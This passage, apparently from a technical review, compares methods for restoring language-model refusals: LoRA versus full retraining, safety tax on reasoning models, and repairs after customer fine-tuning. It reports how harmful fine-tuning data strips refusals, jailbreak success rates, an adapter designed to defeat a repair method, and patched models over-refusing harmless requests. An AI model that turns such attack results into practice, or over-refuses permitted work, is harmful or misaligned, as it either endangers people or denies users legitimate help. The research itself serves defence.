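The damage is clearest in reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Learning to reason this way tends to weaken a model's refusals, so developers follow it with safety training. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the damage from this safety training. They fully retrained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, using five passes over 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe answers. They trained one version on DirectRefusal, a dataset they built in which every answer is a short fixed thought followed by a refusal, and another on SafeChain, whose answers contain long reasoning.

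All figures in the table are percentages. AIME tests competition maths, GPQA tests graduate-level science, and the last column shows the share of BeaverTails questions that got a harmful answer.

| Model | AIME | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
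| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at these tests than it had been before it learned to reason. Huang and colleagues call this loss the safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as J(θ₀) − J(θ), where J is the reasoning score, θ₀ the weights before safety training and θ the weights after it. For this model, the tax was 30.9 points with DirectRefusal and 7.1 with SafeChain, which prevented only about half of the harmful answers. DirectRefusal also lowered the GPQA scores of two other 32-billion-parameter reasoning models by about 15 points each.

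### A rank-1 adapter on reasoning models

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, suspected that full retraining changes more than refusal requires. They subtracted the weights of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B before full safety training from the weights after it, and calculated the stable rank of the change in each layer:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

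The singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest, are the strengths of the independent directions that make up a matrix. A change with only one direction has a stable rank of 1, and a change with 50 equally strong directions has a stable rank of 50. In most layers, the change from full retraining had a stable rank between about 40 and 100. But Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in the activations controls refusal. If so, most of what full retraining changes may not improve safety and may disturb weights the model needs for reasoning.

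Xue and Mirzasoleiman compared LoRA with full fine-tuning by training three reasoning models on the DirectRefusal dataset both ways. The models were DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen at 7 and 14 billion parameters and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama at 8 billion. The LoRA adapter had rank 1 and changed only the MLP blocks, the part of each layer that processes every token separately. They measured safety on BeaverTails and the 310 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, and reasoning on AIME, GPQA and two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP.

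LoRA reached about the same safety as full retraining and kept reasoning close to the original model's level, while full retraining lowered it. This held for all three models and both safety tests. With the adapter, the 14B model scored slightly lower on programming and the 8B model slightly lower on AIME, while the 7B model's scores rose. Xue and Mirzasoleiman report these scores only in plots, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size.

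They then used the 14B model to look for the smallest adapter that would work. Rank 1 gave the best balance of safety and reasoning on AIME and nearly the best on GPQA. Also adapting the attention matrices brought no clear benefit. Each MLP block has three matrices, called the gate, up and down projections. Adapting only the up projection worked about as well as adapting all three, and better on programming. An adapter on layers 17 to 32 of the model's 48 matched one on all layers for AIME and GPQA but did slightly worse on programming. Adapters on 16 early or 16 late layers did noticeably worse.

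The comparison may have favored LoRA over full retraining. Both used the same learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model's weights. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA works best at about ten times the rate that suits full retraining, so a rate that suits LoRA could be too high for full retraining. LoRA also trained for ten passes through the data and full retraining for five, but this difference matters less because Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested the model after every pass.

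Some of the apparent loss in reasoning is also over-refusal. Xue and Mirzasoleiman report that the fully retrained models often refused programming questions unless the test software started the answer for them. DirectRefusal contains only requests that a model should refuse, so it has no examples of when to help.

### Refusals in the model's own words

Changing the training data can also lower the safety tax, even when training can change every weight. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, argue that the damage comes from training on text unlike anything the model would write. They asked the model to put each safety answer into its own words, discarded rewrites that rambled or commented on the task, and trained on the rest. They tested this on s1.1-7B, averaging percentage scores across four reasoning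 tests and three safety tests.

| Training of s1.1-7B | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 38.3 |
| Full, original DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 99.5 |
| Full, reworded | 48.7 | 96.3 |
| Adapter, original DirectRefusal | 58.0 | 38.3 |
| Adapter, reworded | 59.2 | 98.7 |

Rewording the training data recovered 30 of the 39 points lost to full retraining, and 13 of 21 on s1.1-32B. With STAR-1, a dataset of more deliberate safety reasoning, it recovered only 3 of 17 points on the 7B model. The wording of the data therefore explains much of the loss in some cases, and the number of weights trained can't be the only cause.

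The adapter trained on reworded data still beat full retraining on both measures. It was a rank-16 LoRA adapter on a 4-bit copy of the model, trained at a fifth of the learning rate used for full retraining, which could explain its milder side effects. The results for the adapter trained on the original data are harder to interpret. All three safety scores and two of the reasoning scores match the untrained model's to the decimal. Either the adapter barely changed the model or the figures contain an error, so these results are weak evidence that LoRA fails on ordinary refusal data.

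### The same comparison on chat models

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, compared the methods on three ordinary chat models and reported every score. For safety data, they paired each of 4,000 jailbreak prompts with a safe answer for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and with both a safe and a harmful answer for DPO. They also ran full retraining with 12,000 general examples mixed in, because developers usually add such data to protect a model's other skills. They trained the adapter only on safety data.

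Each cell gives the percentage of jailbreaks from the WildJailbreak collection that succeed, followed by the MMLU score, also as a percentage. A good patch has a low jailbreak success rate and an MMLU score close to the one in the top row.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.05 / 70.43 | 18.30 / 54.48 | 56.70 / 56.81 |
| SFT, full, safety data | 0.05 / 67.22 | 0.05 / 9.34 | 0.00 / 6.25 |
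| SFT, full, mixture | 16.25 / 68.84 | 15.30 / 63.41 | 29.35 / 55.50 |
| SFT, LoRA, safety data | 7.80 / 69.47 | 0.45 / 53.49 | 7.15 / 53.36 |
| DPO, full, safety data | 15.95 / 69.98 | 6.45 / 11.83 | 0.05 / 0.16 |
| DPO, full, mixture | 29.95 / 70.50 | 21.15 / 54.98 | 37.20 / 53.04 |
| DPO, LoRA, safety data | 29.40 / 70.20 | 11.15 / 54.40 | 40.00 / 55.12 |

When supervised fine-tuning used only safety data, full retraining blocked almost every attack but badly damaged two of the three models. Their MMLU scores were far below chance, which ignorance alone can't explain. Mou and colleagues read the outputs and found that these models often refused harmless instructions. Qwen2.5-7B was damaged less, but its MATH-500 score still fell from 71.2 to 60.4. With the adapter instead of full retraining, it scored 70.2.

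Adding general data to full retraining repaired most of this damage, but let many attacks through again. The supervised adapter blocked more attacks than full retraining on the mixed data did on all three models. It lowered MMLU scores by about one point on Qwen and Llama and by 3.5 points on Mistral. Training an adapter on the mixed data might have preserved more of Mistral's score, but Mou and colleagues didn't try this. They also didn't test harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, so they can't rule out the local over-refusal that PatchBench found in steering.

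LoRA compares less well with full retraining when the method is preference training. With the same safety pairs, the DPO adapter let through nearly twice as many WildJailbreak attacks as full retraining on Qwen and Llama. On SaladBench, another set of attacks, the adapter let through 15.8% on Qwen, against 2.7% for full retraining. Full DPO lowered Qwen's score by half a point on MMLU and about five points on maths, which a developer might accept, but it made Llama and Mistral nearly useless on MMLU. The supervised adapter remains the best overall choice in the table, but an adapter doesn't necessarily match full retraining on the same data.

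Mou and colleagues also patched the models in three rounds, as a developer would when new jailbreaks keep appearing. They divided 15 kinds of jailbreak into three groups and added one group each round. With supervised adapters, the WildJailbreak success rate on Llama fell from 18.3% to 10.8%, then 5.8%, then 1.5%, and MMLU dropped by less than a point. Full retraining with DPO ended at 8.7% and lowered MMLU by ten points. The two methods differ in both their loss and their number of trainable weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of LoRA. The adapter results still show that repeated training can keep improving one behaviour. Arif and colleagues had a harder task, because each of the soft prompts they combined targeted a different failure.

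### Why might an adapter interfere less?

Mou and colleagues explain their results by looking at which inputs a weight matrix responds to. They split the original matrix into three parts:

W₀ = U S Vᵀ

The columns of V are directions in the layer's input, S holds the strength of the response to each, and U gives the directions of the resulting output. The change made by safety training, ΔW, has its own input directions, V_Δ. If these lie at right angles to the important directions in V₀, then

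V_Δᵀ V₀ ≈ 0

and the change has little effect on inputs that use only the original directions. Suppose ordinary prompts produce the input (3, 0) at some layer and jailbreaks produce (3, 2). A change that responds only to the second number pushes jailbreaks towards refusal and leaves ordinary prompts alone.

Mou and colleagues took the eight strongest input directions of each matrix and measured the greatest overlap between old and new, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. The overlap was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full retraining. Adapters trained on finance or programming overlapped more with the original directions than the safety adapter did, and they damaged general performance more.

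Low overlap is not very surprising, because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.016, and each matrix has thousands of directions besides the top eight. A more direct test is to measure how far the activations move. The supervised adapter moved them less than full retraining did on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks. This happened even though LoRA changed the weights of most layers by a larger distance.

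Xue and Mirzasoleiman also reduced the overlap deliberately. They took a trained adapter for the 14B model and removed everything that lay along the 64 strongest directions of the original weights. Safety fell, so they scaled up what was left to restore it. The modified adapter did better than the ordinary one on AIME and GPQA, slightly better on MBPP and slightly worse on HumanEval. If overlap were the main cause of damage, removing it should have helped more consistently.

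Other research even links right angles to forgetting. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found that LoRA and full fine-tuning leave weight matrices with very different structures. According to a summary of that work by Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, LoRA added new directions nearly at right angles to the old ones, and these directions caused the model to forget. The summarised results come from six classification tasks on RoBERTa-base, a small model. They show that right angles alone don't guarantee that old abilities are safe, but not that a safety adapter must cause forgetting.

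Xue and Mirzasoleiman offer a second explanation, based on a simplified model with a single weight matrix. The matrix starts out perfect at an old task, which stands for reasoning, and then trains on a new one, which stands for safety. Inputs for the new task contain a faint trace of the old task's inputs, and the correct answers ignore it. Any response to the trace counts as an error, so full retraining eventually erases the old task completely. An adapter has too few directions to erase everything. If its rank r is at least the rank the new task needs, r_new, then apart from a negligible term

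old-task loss ≤ C · (r − r_new) / d_old

C is the loss of a model that has forgotten the old task entirely, and d_old is the stable rank of the old task. If safety needs rank 1, the adapter has rank 4 and the old task is reasoning with a stable rank of 100, the loss is at most 3% of C. With the same safety and adapter ranks but an old task of stable rank 3, the limit is 100% of C, so it doesn't rule out forgetting the task entirely.

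This is a reason to prefer low ranks, but the erasure is only expected if training runs to convergence. When the trace is faint, the pressure to erase it is weak, so a short run could stop long before much is lost. Mou and colleagues also found that rank made only a slight difference in practice, and that very small ranks did somewhat more damage to general performance, the opposite of what this formula implies.

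The theory predicts that LoRA should do worse when the ability being preserved is simple. Xue and Mirzasoleiman report a result that fits this prediction. On Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, LoRA gave no useful balance between safety and instruction following. They suggest that following instructions involves fewer dimensions than reasoning, but they didn't measure the dimensions of either. The three larger chat models that Mou and colleagues patched kept most of their abilities, so the failure may have more to do with the model's small size or the training settings.

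### When does LoRA match full training in general?

Thinking Machines tested LoRA on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512, searching for the best learning rate each time. On small and medium datasets for instruction following and reasoning, LoRA learned as well as full retraining. It did worse when the data exceeded what the adapter could store, and sometimes with large batches. Adapting only the attention matrices worked worse than adapting the MLP blocks, and adapting both was no better than adapting the MLP blocks alone, as Xue and Mirzasoleiman had also found.

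In reinforcement learning, where the model tries out answers and receives a score, even rank 1 was enough. Thinking Machines explains that this training provides little information compared with what the adapter can hold. Training on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each gives 320,000 scores, or 320,000 bits if each score carries one bit. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million trained numbers, which is ample room for that. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) also describes an experiment on LLaMA-7B in which LoRA matched or slightly beat full retraining at reinforcement learning from human preferences.

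Refusal datasets of 1,000 to 4,000 examples are small by these standards, so capacity is unlikely to limit a safety adapter. But these experiments mostly measure how well a model learns the new material. They don't test how it handles harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

### A controlled test on classifying prompts

Alderete and colleagues ran the most carefully controlled comparison, though on a different task. They trained models with 400 million parameters to label prompts as safe or unsafe, using 29,095 examples and up to 15 runs per method. They tested an encoder, which reads a prompt in both directions at once, and a decoder, which reads from left to right, as chat models do. One version of the decoder also learned to write a one-sentence reason after its label.

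Each cell gives the LoRA result, then the full retraining result. The first three rows show balanced accuracy, which is the average of the model's accuracy on safe prompts and its accuracy on unsafe prompts. Guessing scores 50%. The last row shows the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts that the model wrongly flagged, so lower is better.

| Test | Encoder | Decoder | Decoder with reason |
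|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts like the training data | 82.6 / 84.6 | 78.0 / 80.8 | 82.7 / 82.6 |
| WildJailbreak | 63.8 / 69.6 | 54.5 / 56.5 | 69.0 / 68.7 |
| ToxicChat, real user prompts | 79.1 / 82.4 | 75.4 / 77.1 | 84.5 / 86.3 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 37.9 / 27.1 | 61.7 / 53.3 | 29.1 / 34.2 |

Full retraining generalised better than LoRA in the two versions that did not write reasons. With the encoder, its lead grew from 2 points on familiar prompts to almost 6 on jailbreaks, and it raised far fewer false alarms. When the decoder learned to write reasons, the two methods were nearly level on jailbreaks, and LoRA raised fewer false alarms.

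These results used learning rates taken from earlier research. Alderete and colleagues then searched for the encoder's best learning rate under each method and repeated the test on familiar prompts with new training runs. LoRA scored 84.45% and full retraining 84.07%, a difference well inside the 2-point margin they had fixed in advance. LoRA's earlier learning rate had been too high. The wider gaps on unfamiliar prompts were measured with the earlier rates, so better tuning might close them too.

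Once again, the best learning rate for LoRA was ten times the best rate for full retraining. This gives more reason to doubt Xue and Mirzasoleiman's use of one rate for both, although a small encoder is only a rough guide to a 14B reasoning model.

Classifying prompts is also easier to add to a model than refusing them. The classifier outputs only a verdict, and in some versions a reason, so users wouldn't notice if training made it worse at maths. A patched chat model has to recognise the danger, change its answer, and keep doing everything else as before. The study therefore provides evidence about how well an adapter learns to recognise danger, but not about the safety tax.

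Two further results suggest that adapters may work less well near the boundary between harmless and harmful requests. *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied examples on which human labellers disagreed. The loss on these examples rose during LoRA training but fell during full retraining. The task was judging whether one sentence follows from another, but disputed safety requests could behave similarly. *Safin-1* (2026) tested rank-8 safety adapters on models with 4 and 35 billion parameters. The adapters caused substantially more over-refusal than a method that used matched training but stored the result in a persistent state. The comparison did not include a fully retrained model, so it doesn't show whether full retraining avoids this problem.

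### Strengthening a refusal or teaching a new behaviour

Small adapters may work well on refusals because the model can already refuse. Qwen-32B gave harmful answers to only 17% of BeaverTails questions before reasoning training raised the figure to 60%. Without a patch, the Llama model that Mou and colleagues used resisted 82% of WildJailbreak attacks. For these models, safety training has to make refusals more frequent.

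Xie and colleagues raised s1.1-7B's average safety score from 38.3% to 89.3% with full retraining on just ten DirectRefusal examples. Using ten STAR-1 examples instead raised it to 98.2%. Ten examples can't teach a model what makes thousands of different requests dangerous, so most of that knowledge must already have been in the model.

The model learned to refuse easily, but it also began refusing harmless prompts, so most of the remaining work is teaching it when not to refuse. The original model answered all the harmless prompts in XSTest. After training on ten DirectRefusal examples it answered only 52%, and after ten from STAR-1 only 30%. It did no better with 1,000 DirectRefusal examples, answering 50%. The best result after training, 81%, came from the full version of R1-ACT, a dataset that also shows the model how to conclude that a request is harmless.

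None of these refusal experiments tests a case where the model lacks the needed behaviour. A model might fail to recognise a dangerous laboratory procedure because it lacks the relevant chemistry knowledge, and training it on more refusals of familiar requests wouldn't supply that knowledge. The closest evidence is the classification study. The untrained encoder and decoder scored 51.5% and 48.0%, no better than guessing, and rank-16 adapters raised them to between 78% and 83%. But the untrained scores only reflect which word, "safe" or "unsafe", each model gave the higher probability. The models may have represented the difference internally without being able to express it.

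The simplified model gives a reason for caution about using a rank-1 adapter in such cases. If the new task has a stable rank of d_new, an adapter of rank r leaves a loss of at least

C · (1 − r / d_new)

A rank-1 adapter may be enough if refusal needs one direction, but it leaves at least 97.5% of the loss if a missing skill needs 40 equally important directions. Results from Thinking Machines suggest a higher rank could solve this, since higher-rank adapters performed as well as full retraining on reasoning data. A developer would still have to test a higher-rank adapter on the failure itself, with enough examples to teach the missing skill.

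## Can a small change restore safety lost in customisation?

Companies that offer fine-tuning train a private copy of their model on examples that a customer uploads. The customer may want better database queries, or call summaries in a house style. Such data rarely contains refusals, so the loss doesn't reward the model for refusing, and its refusals often weaken as the weights change. The provider then has to restore them without undoing the customisation. HyperSafe and Safety Direction Adapter do this through the model's activations. Other methods change the customised weights again, by arithmetic or by further training.

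### How harmless training weakens refusals

In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) trained adapters on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. After one pass through the data, the share of harmful test prompts to which Llama-2-chat-7B gave harmful answers rose from zero to 24% with a rank-16 adapter and 32% with a rank-32 adapter. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 1% to 12% and 9%, respectively.

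How much safety a model loses in customisation depends on the task it is trained on. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) measured an attack success rate of 1.5% for the original Llama-3.1-8B. The rate rose to 7.6% after training on school maths, 18.5% after database queries and 30.9% after dialogue summaries. When they mixed 100 harmful examples into any of these datasets, it went above 93%. *RefusalGuard* (2026) likewise reports that training adapters on maths substantially reduced safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, but less than training on harmful data did.

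To find the cause, Li, Si and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the original Llama-2-chat-7B's activations to tell harmful exchanges from harmless ones, then applied it to the customised model. Its accuracy fell by more than 10% at every layer. Customisation had therefore changed how the model represents harm, but a new classifier trained on the customised model might still have found the information. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) cites evidence that a model can still represent a request as harmful while answering it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that training on harmless data disrupts the connection between such representations and refusal. If so, a repair only has to restore that connection, which would explain why a small change can be enough.

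### Adding back a safety difference

The simplest repair treats safety as a difference between two sets of weights. The provider trains a copy of its original model on harmful answers until it becomes unsafe, subtracts the unsafe weights from the original ones, and adds the result to the customised model:

θ_repaired = θ_custom + λ · (θ_original − θ_unsafe)

Each θ stands for all the weights of one model, and λ sets the strength of the repair. The repair works only if the models have the same architecture, and it assumes that changes to the same starting model can be added together without interfering with each other.

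Suppose a model has two weights. The first mostly affects refusals and the second mostly affects the customer's task. The original model is (2, 3), and harmful training turns it into (1, 4), so the safety difference is (1, −1). The customer's training produces (1.5, 4), which weakens refusals by 0.5 and improves the task by 1. Adding the full safety difference (λ = 1) gives (2.5, 3), which refuses more than the original and loses all the task learning. Adding half of it (λ = 0.5) gives (2, 3.5), which restores refusals exactly but still loses half the task learning. Task learning is lost because harmful training also moved the second weight. If the difference had been (1, 0), adding half of it would have restored refusals without losing any task learning.

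*Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (2024) introduced this kind of repair for customised language models and called it RESTA. On Llama-2, averaged over several customer tasks, RESTA reduced the unsafe score from 33.6% to 12.2% for models customised with adapters or similar small additions, and from 22.2% to 4.3% for fully retrained ones.

Choosing λ is harder for a provider with many customers. In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) applied RESTA at the same strength to a malicious customer's model and to the model of a harmless customer who wanted dialogue summaries. As they increased the strength, the share of safe answers from the malicious customer's model rose from 10.5% to 74.4%, but the harmless customer's summary score fell from 50.4 to 6.3.

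### SafePatching: two differences that pull apart

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching*, used weight differences to reduce both harmful answers and over-refusal. They worked on ordinary chat models, not customised ones. Their method, SafePatching, trains two copies of a model on the same harmful answers. One copy learns to make those answers less likely, and its difference from the original, P₁, strengthens safety. The other learns to give the answers, and its difference, P₂, reduces over-refusal. The repaired model is

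θ_repaired = θ + (αP₁ + βP₂) / p

where α and β set the strength of each patch. Each patch keeps only a fraction p of its weight changes, and dividing by p makes up for the ones it drops. If half survive, for example, the method doubles them.

The two patches come from opposite training goals, so adding both in full could cancel much of their effect. SafePatching estimates how much each weight change matters to each goal. It then favours changes important to one goal but not the other, and fills the rest of the quota with randomly chosen changes.

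On Llama-2-7B-Chat, adding the two patches with careful selection cut the average success rate of four jailbreaks from 24% to 7%, and refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 8% to 3%. Without the selection, the patches worked almost as well against jailbreaks but left XSTest refusals at 7%, so the selection mostly helped with over-refusal. A version of RESTA raised jailbreak success on the same model to 40% and XSTest refusals to 66%. Adding a safety difference can evidently do harm when the model has no lost safety to restore.

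### TRACE: training the patch on damage of every degree

RESTA takes its patch from a single unsafe model and leaves the provider to find a strength that suits every customer. TRACE uses the same addition but trains the patch itself, as a rank-64 LoRA adapter, so that it works on models with different amounts of damage. The provider simulates a customer's training and repairs the model as it deteriorates, alternating between two steps:

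1. With the patch switched off, training updates all the weights of the simulated customer's model on a batch of harmful answers and a batch of ordinary tasks.
2. With those weights frozen and the patch switched on, training updates only the patch, on refusals of the harmful requests and on the same kind of ordinary tasks.

In symbols, with φ for the patch and η for the sizes of the training steps:

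θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η₁ ∇L(θₜ₋₁; harmful answers, tasks)

φₜ = φₜ₋₁ − η₂ ∇L(θₜ + φₜ₋₁; refusals, tasks)

Each update moves the patch against the gradient ∇L, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Over thousands of updates, the patch is trained to restore refusals in a slightly damaged model, then in a badly damaged one, without making the model worse at its tasks. The provider trains the patch once for each base model and adds it unchanged to every customer's model, with no strength setting to tune. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, training took about 21 minutes on eight graphics processors, and adding the patch to a customer's model took 0.4 seconds.

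Li, He and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B after full retraining on three harmful datasets. With TRACE, both models answered safely every time on StrongREJECT. On the hardest dataset, 1,000 examples from SafeRLHF, the best competing repair produced safe answers only 23% of the time on Llama and 38% on Qwen. TRACE changed scores on the customers' own tasks by at most 1.7 points. SafeDelta, which removes parts of the customer's weight change that look unsafe, also did well on safety when harmful and useful examples were mixed, but it cut Llama's maths score from 40% to 2%.

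Li, He and colleagues removed parts of the training to see where the improvement comes from. Without a repair, the damaged model used for this test answered 10% of harmful prompts safely. A patch trained only on the original model raised this to 16%, one trained only on the most damaged state gave 9%, and one trained on the full sequence of states gave 100%. Leaving ordinary tasks out of either step made the patched model repeat the same tokens and reduced its MMLU score to 24.7%, about what guessing gives. The complete patch lowered MMLU by only 0.3 points.

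The biggest gap in this evidence concerns over-refusal. Every refusal in the patch's training data is the same sentence, and the tests of usefulness cover summaries, database queries, maths and MMLU, none of which comes close to a dangerous subject. Li, He and colleagues acknowledge that they restored behaviour on clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests, but not the original boundary between them. PatchBench found that steering often causes damage near this boundary.

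### One safety example

Zhang and colleagues' repair needs much less preparation. They train the customised model on a single exchange, in which a user asks how to bypass system security checks and the model declines. The training passes through this example ten times, making ten updates, and takes a minute or two.

They searched 256 candidates for an example that would make the repaired model behave like the original on harmful prompts and like the customised model on task prompts. How well the repair worked depended on the example. On a Llama-2-7B-Chat model damaged by 100 harmful examples, two general refusals brought the attack success rate down from 95% to zero, but a refusal to write malware left it at 16%.

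The main tests used three open models and three amounts of harmful data. The figures are attack success rates in percent on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests.

| Model | Original | After 100 / 500 / 1,000 harmful examples | After repair, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 95.5 / 98.5 / 99.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6 | 98.5 / 99.1 / 100.0 | 16.4 / 16.4 / 17.0 |
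| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1 | 98.8 / 99.1 / 100.0 | 10.0 / 10.3 / 10.6 |

The "full" recovery Zhang and colleagues claim therefore means a return to the original level of safety or slightly better. After the repair, Mistral-7B still answered one harmful request in six. They also repaired GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which reduced the attack success rate from 96.4% to zero. That repair used ten examples, the minimum the service accepts.

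The repair hardly lowered performance on the customers' tasks. In models trained on a task plus 1,000 harmful examples, maths scores stayed at 84.5% for Llama, 51.0% for Mistral and 80.2% for Qwen. Scores for database queries and summaries fell by at most 0.1 points. The MMLU score of Llama-2-7B-Chat customised for database queries fell from 45.78% to 45.76%. Using more safety examples improved safety only slightly and lowered task scores.

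Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the repaired models refused harmless requests that sound dangerous. The models may have refused too many of them, since ten plain refusals were enough to make s1.1-7B over-refuse in Xie and colleagues' tests.

### Does a low-rank gradient explain it?

The gradient of the loss for one weight matrix is itself a matrix, with one number for each weight. Zhang and colleagues split the gradient of a safety example into independent directions and calculated how much of it the strongest k directions contain:

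share(k) = (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

Here σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the gradient's singular values. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 20 directions, out of thousands, accounted for 92% of the gradient. Moving the weights along only 20 directions was enough to restore refusals, but moving them too far made the model refuse harmless requests.

The 92% figure is weaker support than it seems. A gradient for one example is a sum with one term per token:

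G = e₁x₁ᵀ + e₂x₂ᵀ + … + eₙxₙᵀ

Here xₜ is the matrix's input at token t, and eₜ is the error signal at its output. Each term has rank 1, so the rank of G can't exceed the number of tokens. A question and answer of a few dozen tokens will always have a low-rank gradient, whatever the topic.

Zhang and colleagues also provide more direct evidence for the claim by comparing the main directions of one example's gradient with those of the average gradient over the whole safety set. On a scale where 1 is complete overlap, the chosen example scored 0.88 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.94 on Qwen2.5-7B. Training on one refusal therefore pushes the weights in much the same directions as training on hundreds. This fits the results, but the refusals also share much of their wording, which would raise the overlap by itself.

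### Predicting a safe adapter from an unsafe one

Someone who downloads a customised adapter from a public site usually has neither its training data nor a set of safety examples. *You Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) presents NeWTral, a system that takes the adapter's weights as input and outputs safer ones.

NeWTral contains two networks, called translators, that learn from pairs of adapters made for eight fields, including medicine, law and chemistry. One adapter in each pair learned only the field, and the other, the safe adapter, also learned refusals. The translators learn to turn the first kind into the second. The conservative translator moves the weights about a quarter of the distance to the safe adapter. The aggressive one moves them slightly more than the whole distance and makes adapters from different fields almost identical, which removes much of what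 made them useful.

A third network, the gate, mixes the two outputs separately for each thin matrix in the adapter:

W_new = (1 − g) · W_conservative + g · W_aggressive

The gate calculates g, between 0 and 1, from the matrix's layer and statistics such as the average and spread of its weights. If the conservative translator sets a weight to 0.4, the aggressive one sets it to 1.0, and g is 0.25, the new weight is 0.55. In Qwen2.5-7B, g was usually low and had a correlation of 0.85 with how far each matrix was from its safe counterpart, though the gate is never given the safe adapter.

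Each cell below gives the attack success rate in percent, then the change in accuracy on harmless questions in the adapter's field, in percentage points.

| Model | Untreated | Conservative | Aggressive | Mixed by the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.9 | 18.7 / −3.9 | 24.1 / −34.4 | 7.2 / −8.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.3 | 36.6 / −0.6 | 18.4 / −43.3 | 9.3 / −6.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 65.8 | 41.8 / +0.6 | 4.0 / −20.6 | 17.0 / −0.6 |
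| Qwen2.5-72B | 60.3 | 39.4 / +1.9 | 2.4 / −7.5 | 19.1 / −8.1 |

The gate usually gives the best compromise, but it is not best on every measure. On Qwen2.5-72B, the aggressive translator was much safer than the gate and lost no more correct answers, though its replies resembled the original expert's far less. The accuracy changes are imprecise because they come from 160 questions, and most have a standard error of two to four points.

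Arazzi and colleagues chose to test NeWTral on base models that had never learned to refuse, so that any refusal after the repair must come from the new adapter weights. These experiments therefore don't restore lost safety in the strict sense.

The method worked less well on adapters made by other people. Across 14 downloaded from Hugging Face, the share of misuse prompts that got a coherent harmful answer fell from 49% to 35%. Twelve adapters improved and two got slightly worse. Of 1,000 answers, 207 changed from harmful to safe and 61 changed the other way. Five of the adapters had been built for chat models but ran on base models in this test, so their results don't show how they would behave in normal use. A publisher who has a copy of NeWTral can design an adapter to defeat it. One such adapter answered 85% of harmful questions after the repair, compared with 2.5% for the same adapter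 without the attack.

Arazzi and colleagues argue that no single fixed correction can repair every adapter. They compared the weight changes that separated safe from unsafe adapters in different fields and found them almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028. This shows that separate training runs made adapters safe through different changes, but it does not rule out a shared change that would work. TRACE's single patch repaired models customised for summaries, database queries and maths, though it was restoring refusals that the base models had already learned.

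### Do the claims about full recovery conflict?

Li, Si and colleagues concluded in *SaLoRA* that repairs made after customisation can't fully restore safety. A year later, Zhang and colleagues reported that a repair using one example could. Both studies used Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, but they damaged, repaired and tested the models differently. This table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer. It includes a retest of the one-example repair by Li, He and colleagues, converted from their published shares of safe answers.

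| Study and model | Damage | Repair | Test | Before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SaLoRA*, Llama-2-chat-7B | Harmless instructions, rank-16 adapter | Reminder prompt, steering or projection | AdvBench | 24 → 12 to 16 |
| *SaLoRA*, Llama-3.1-8B | Same | Same | AdvBench | 12 → 7 to 10 |
| *Safety at One Shot*, Llama-3.1-8B | 1,000 harmful examples | One example | HEx-PHI | 99 → 0 |
| *TRACE*, Llama-3.1-8B | 100 from ShadowAlignment | One example | StrongREJECT | 82 → 0 |
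| *TRACE*, Llama-3.1-8B | 500 from PureBad | One example | StrongREJECT | 90 → 33 |
| *TRACE*, Llama-3.1-8B | 1,000 from SafeRLHF | One example | StrongREJECT | 89 → 87 |
| *TRACE*, Qwen3.5-9B | 1,000 from SafeRLHF | One example | StrongREJECT | 98 → 98 |

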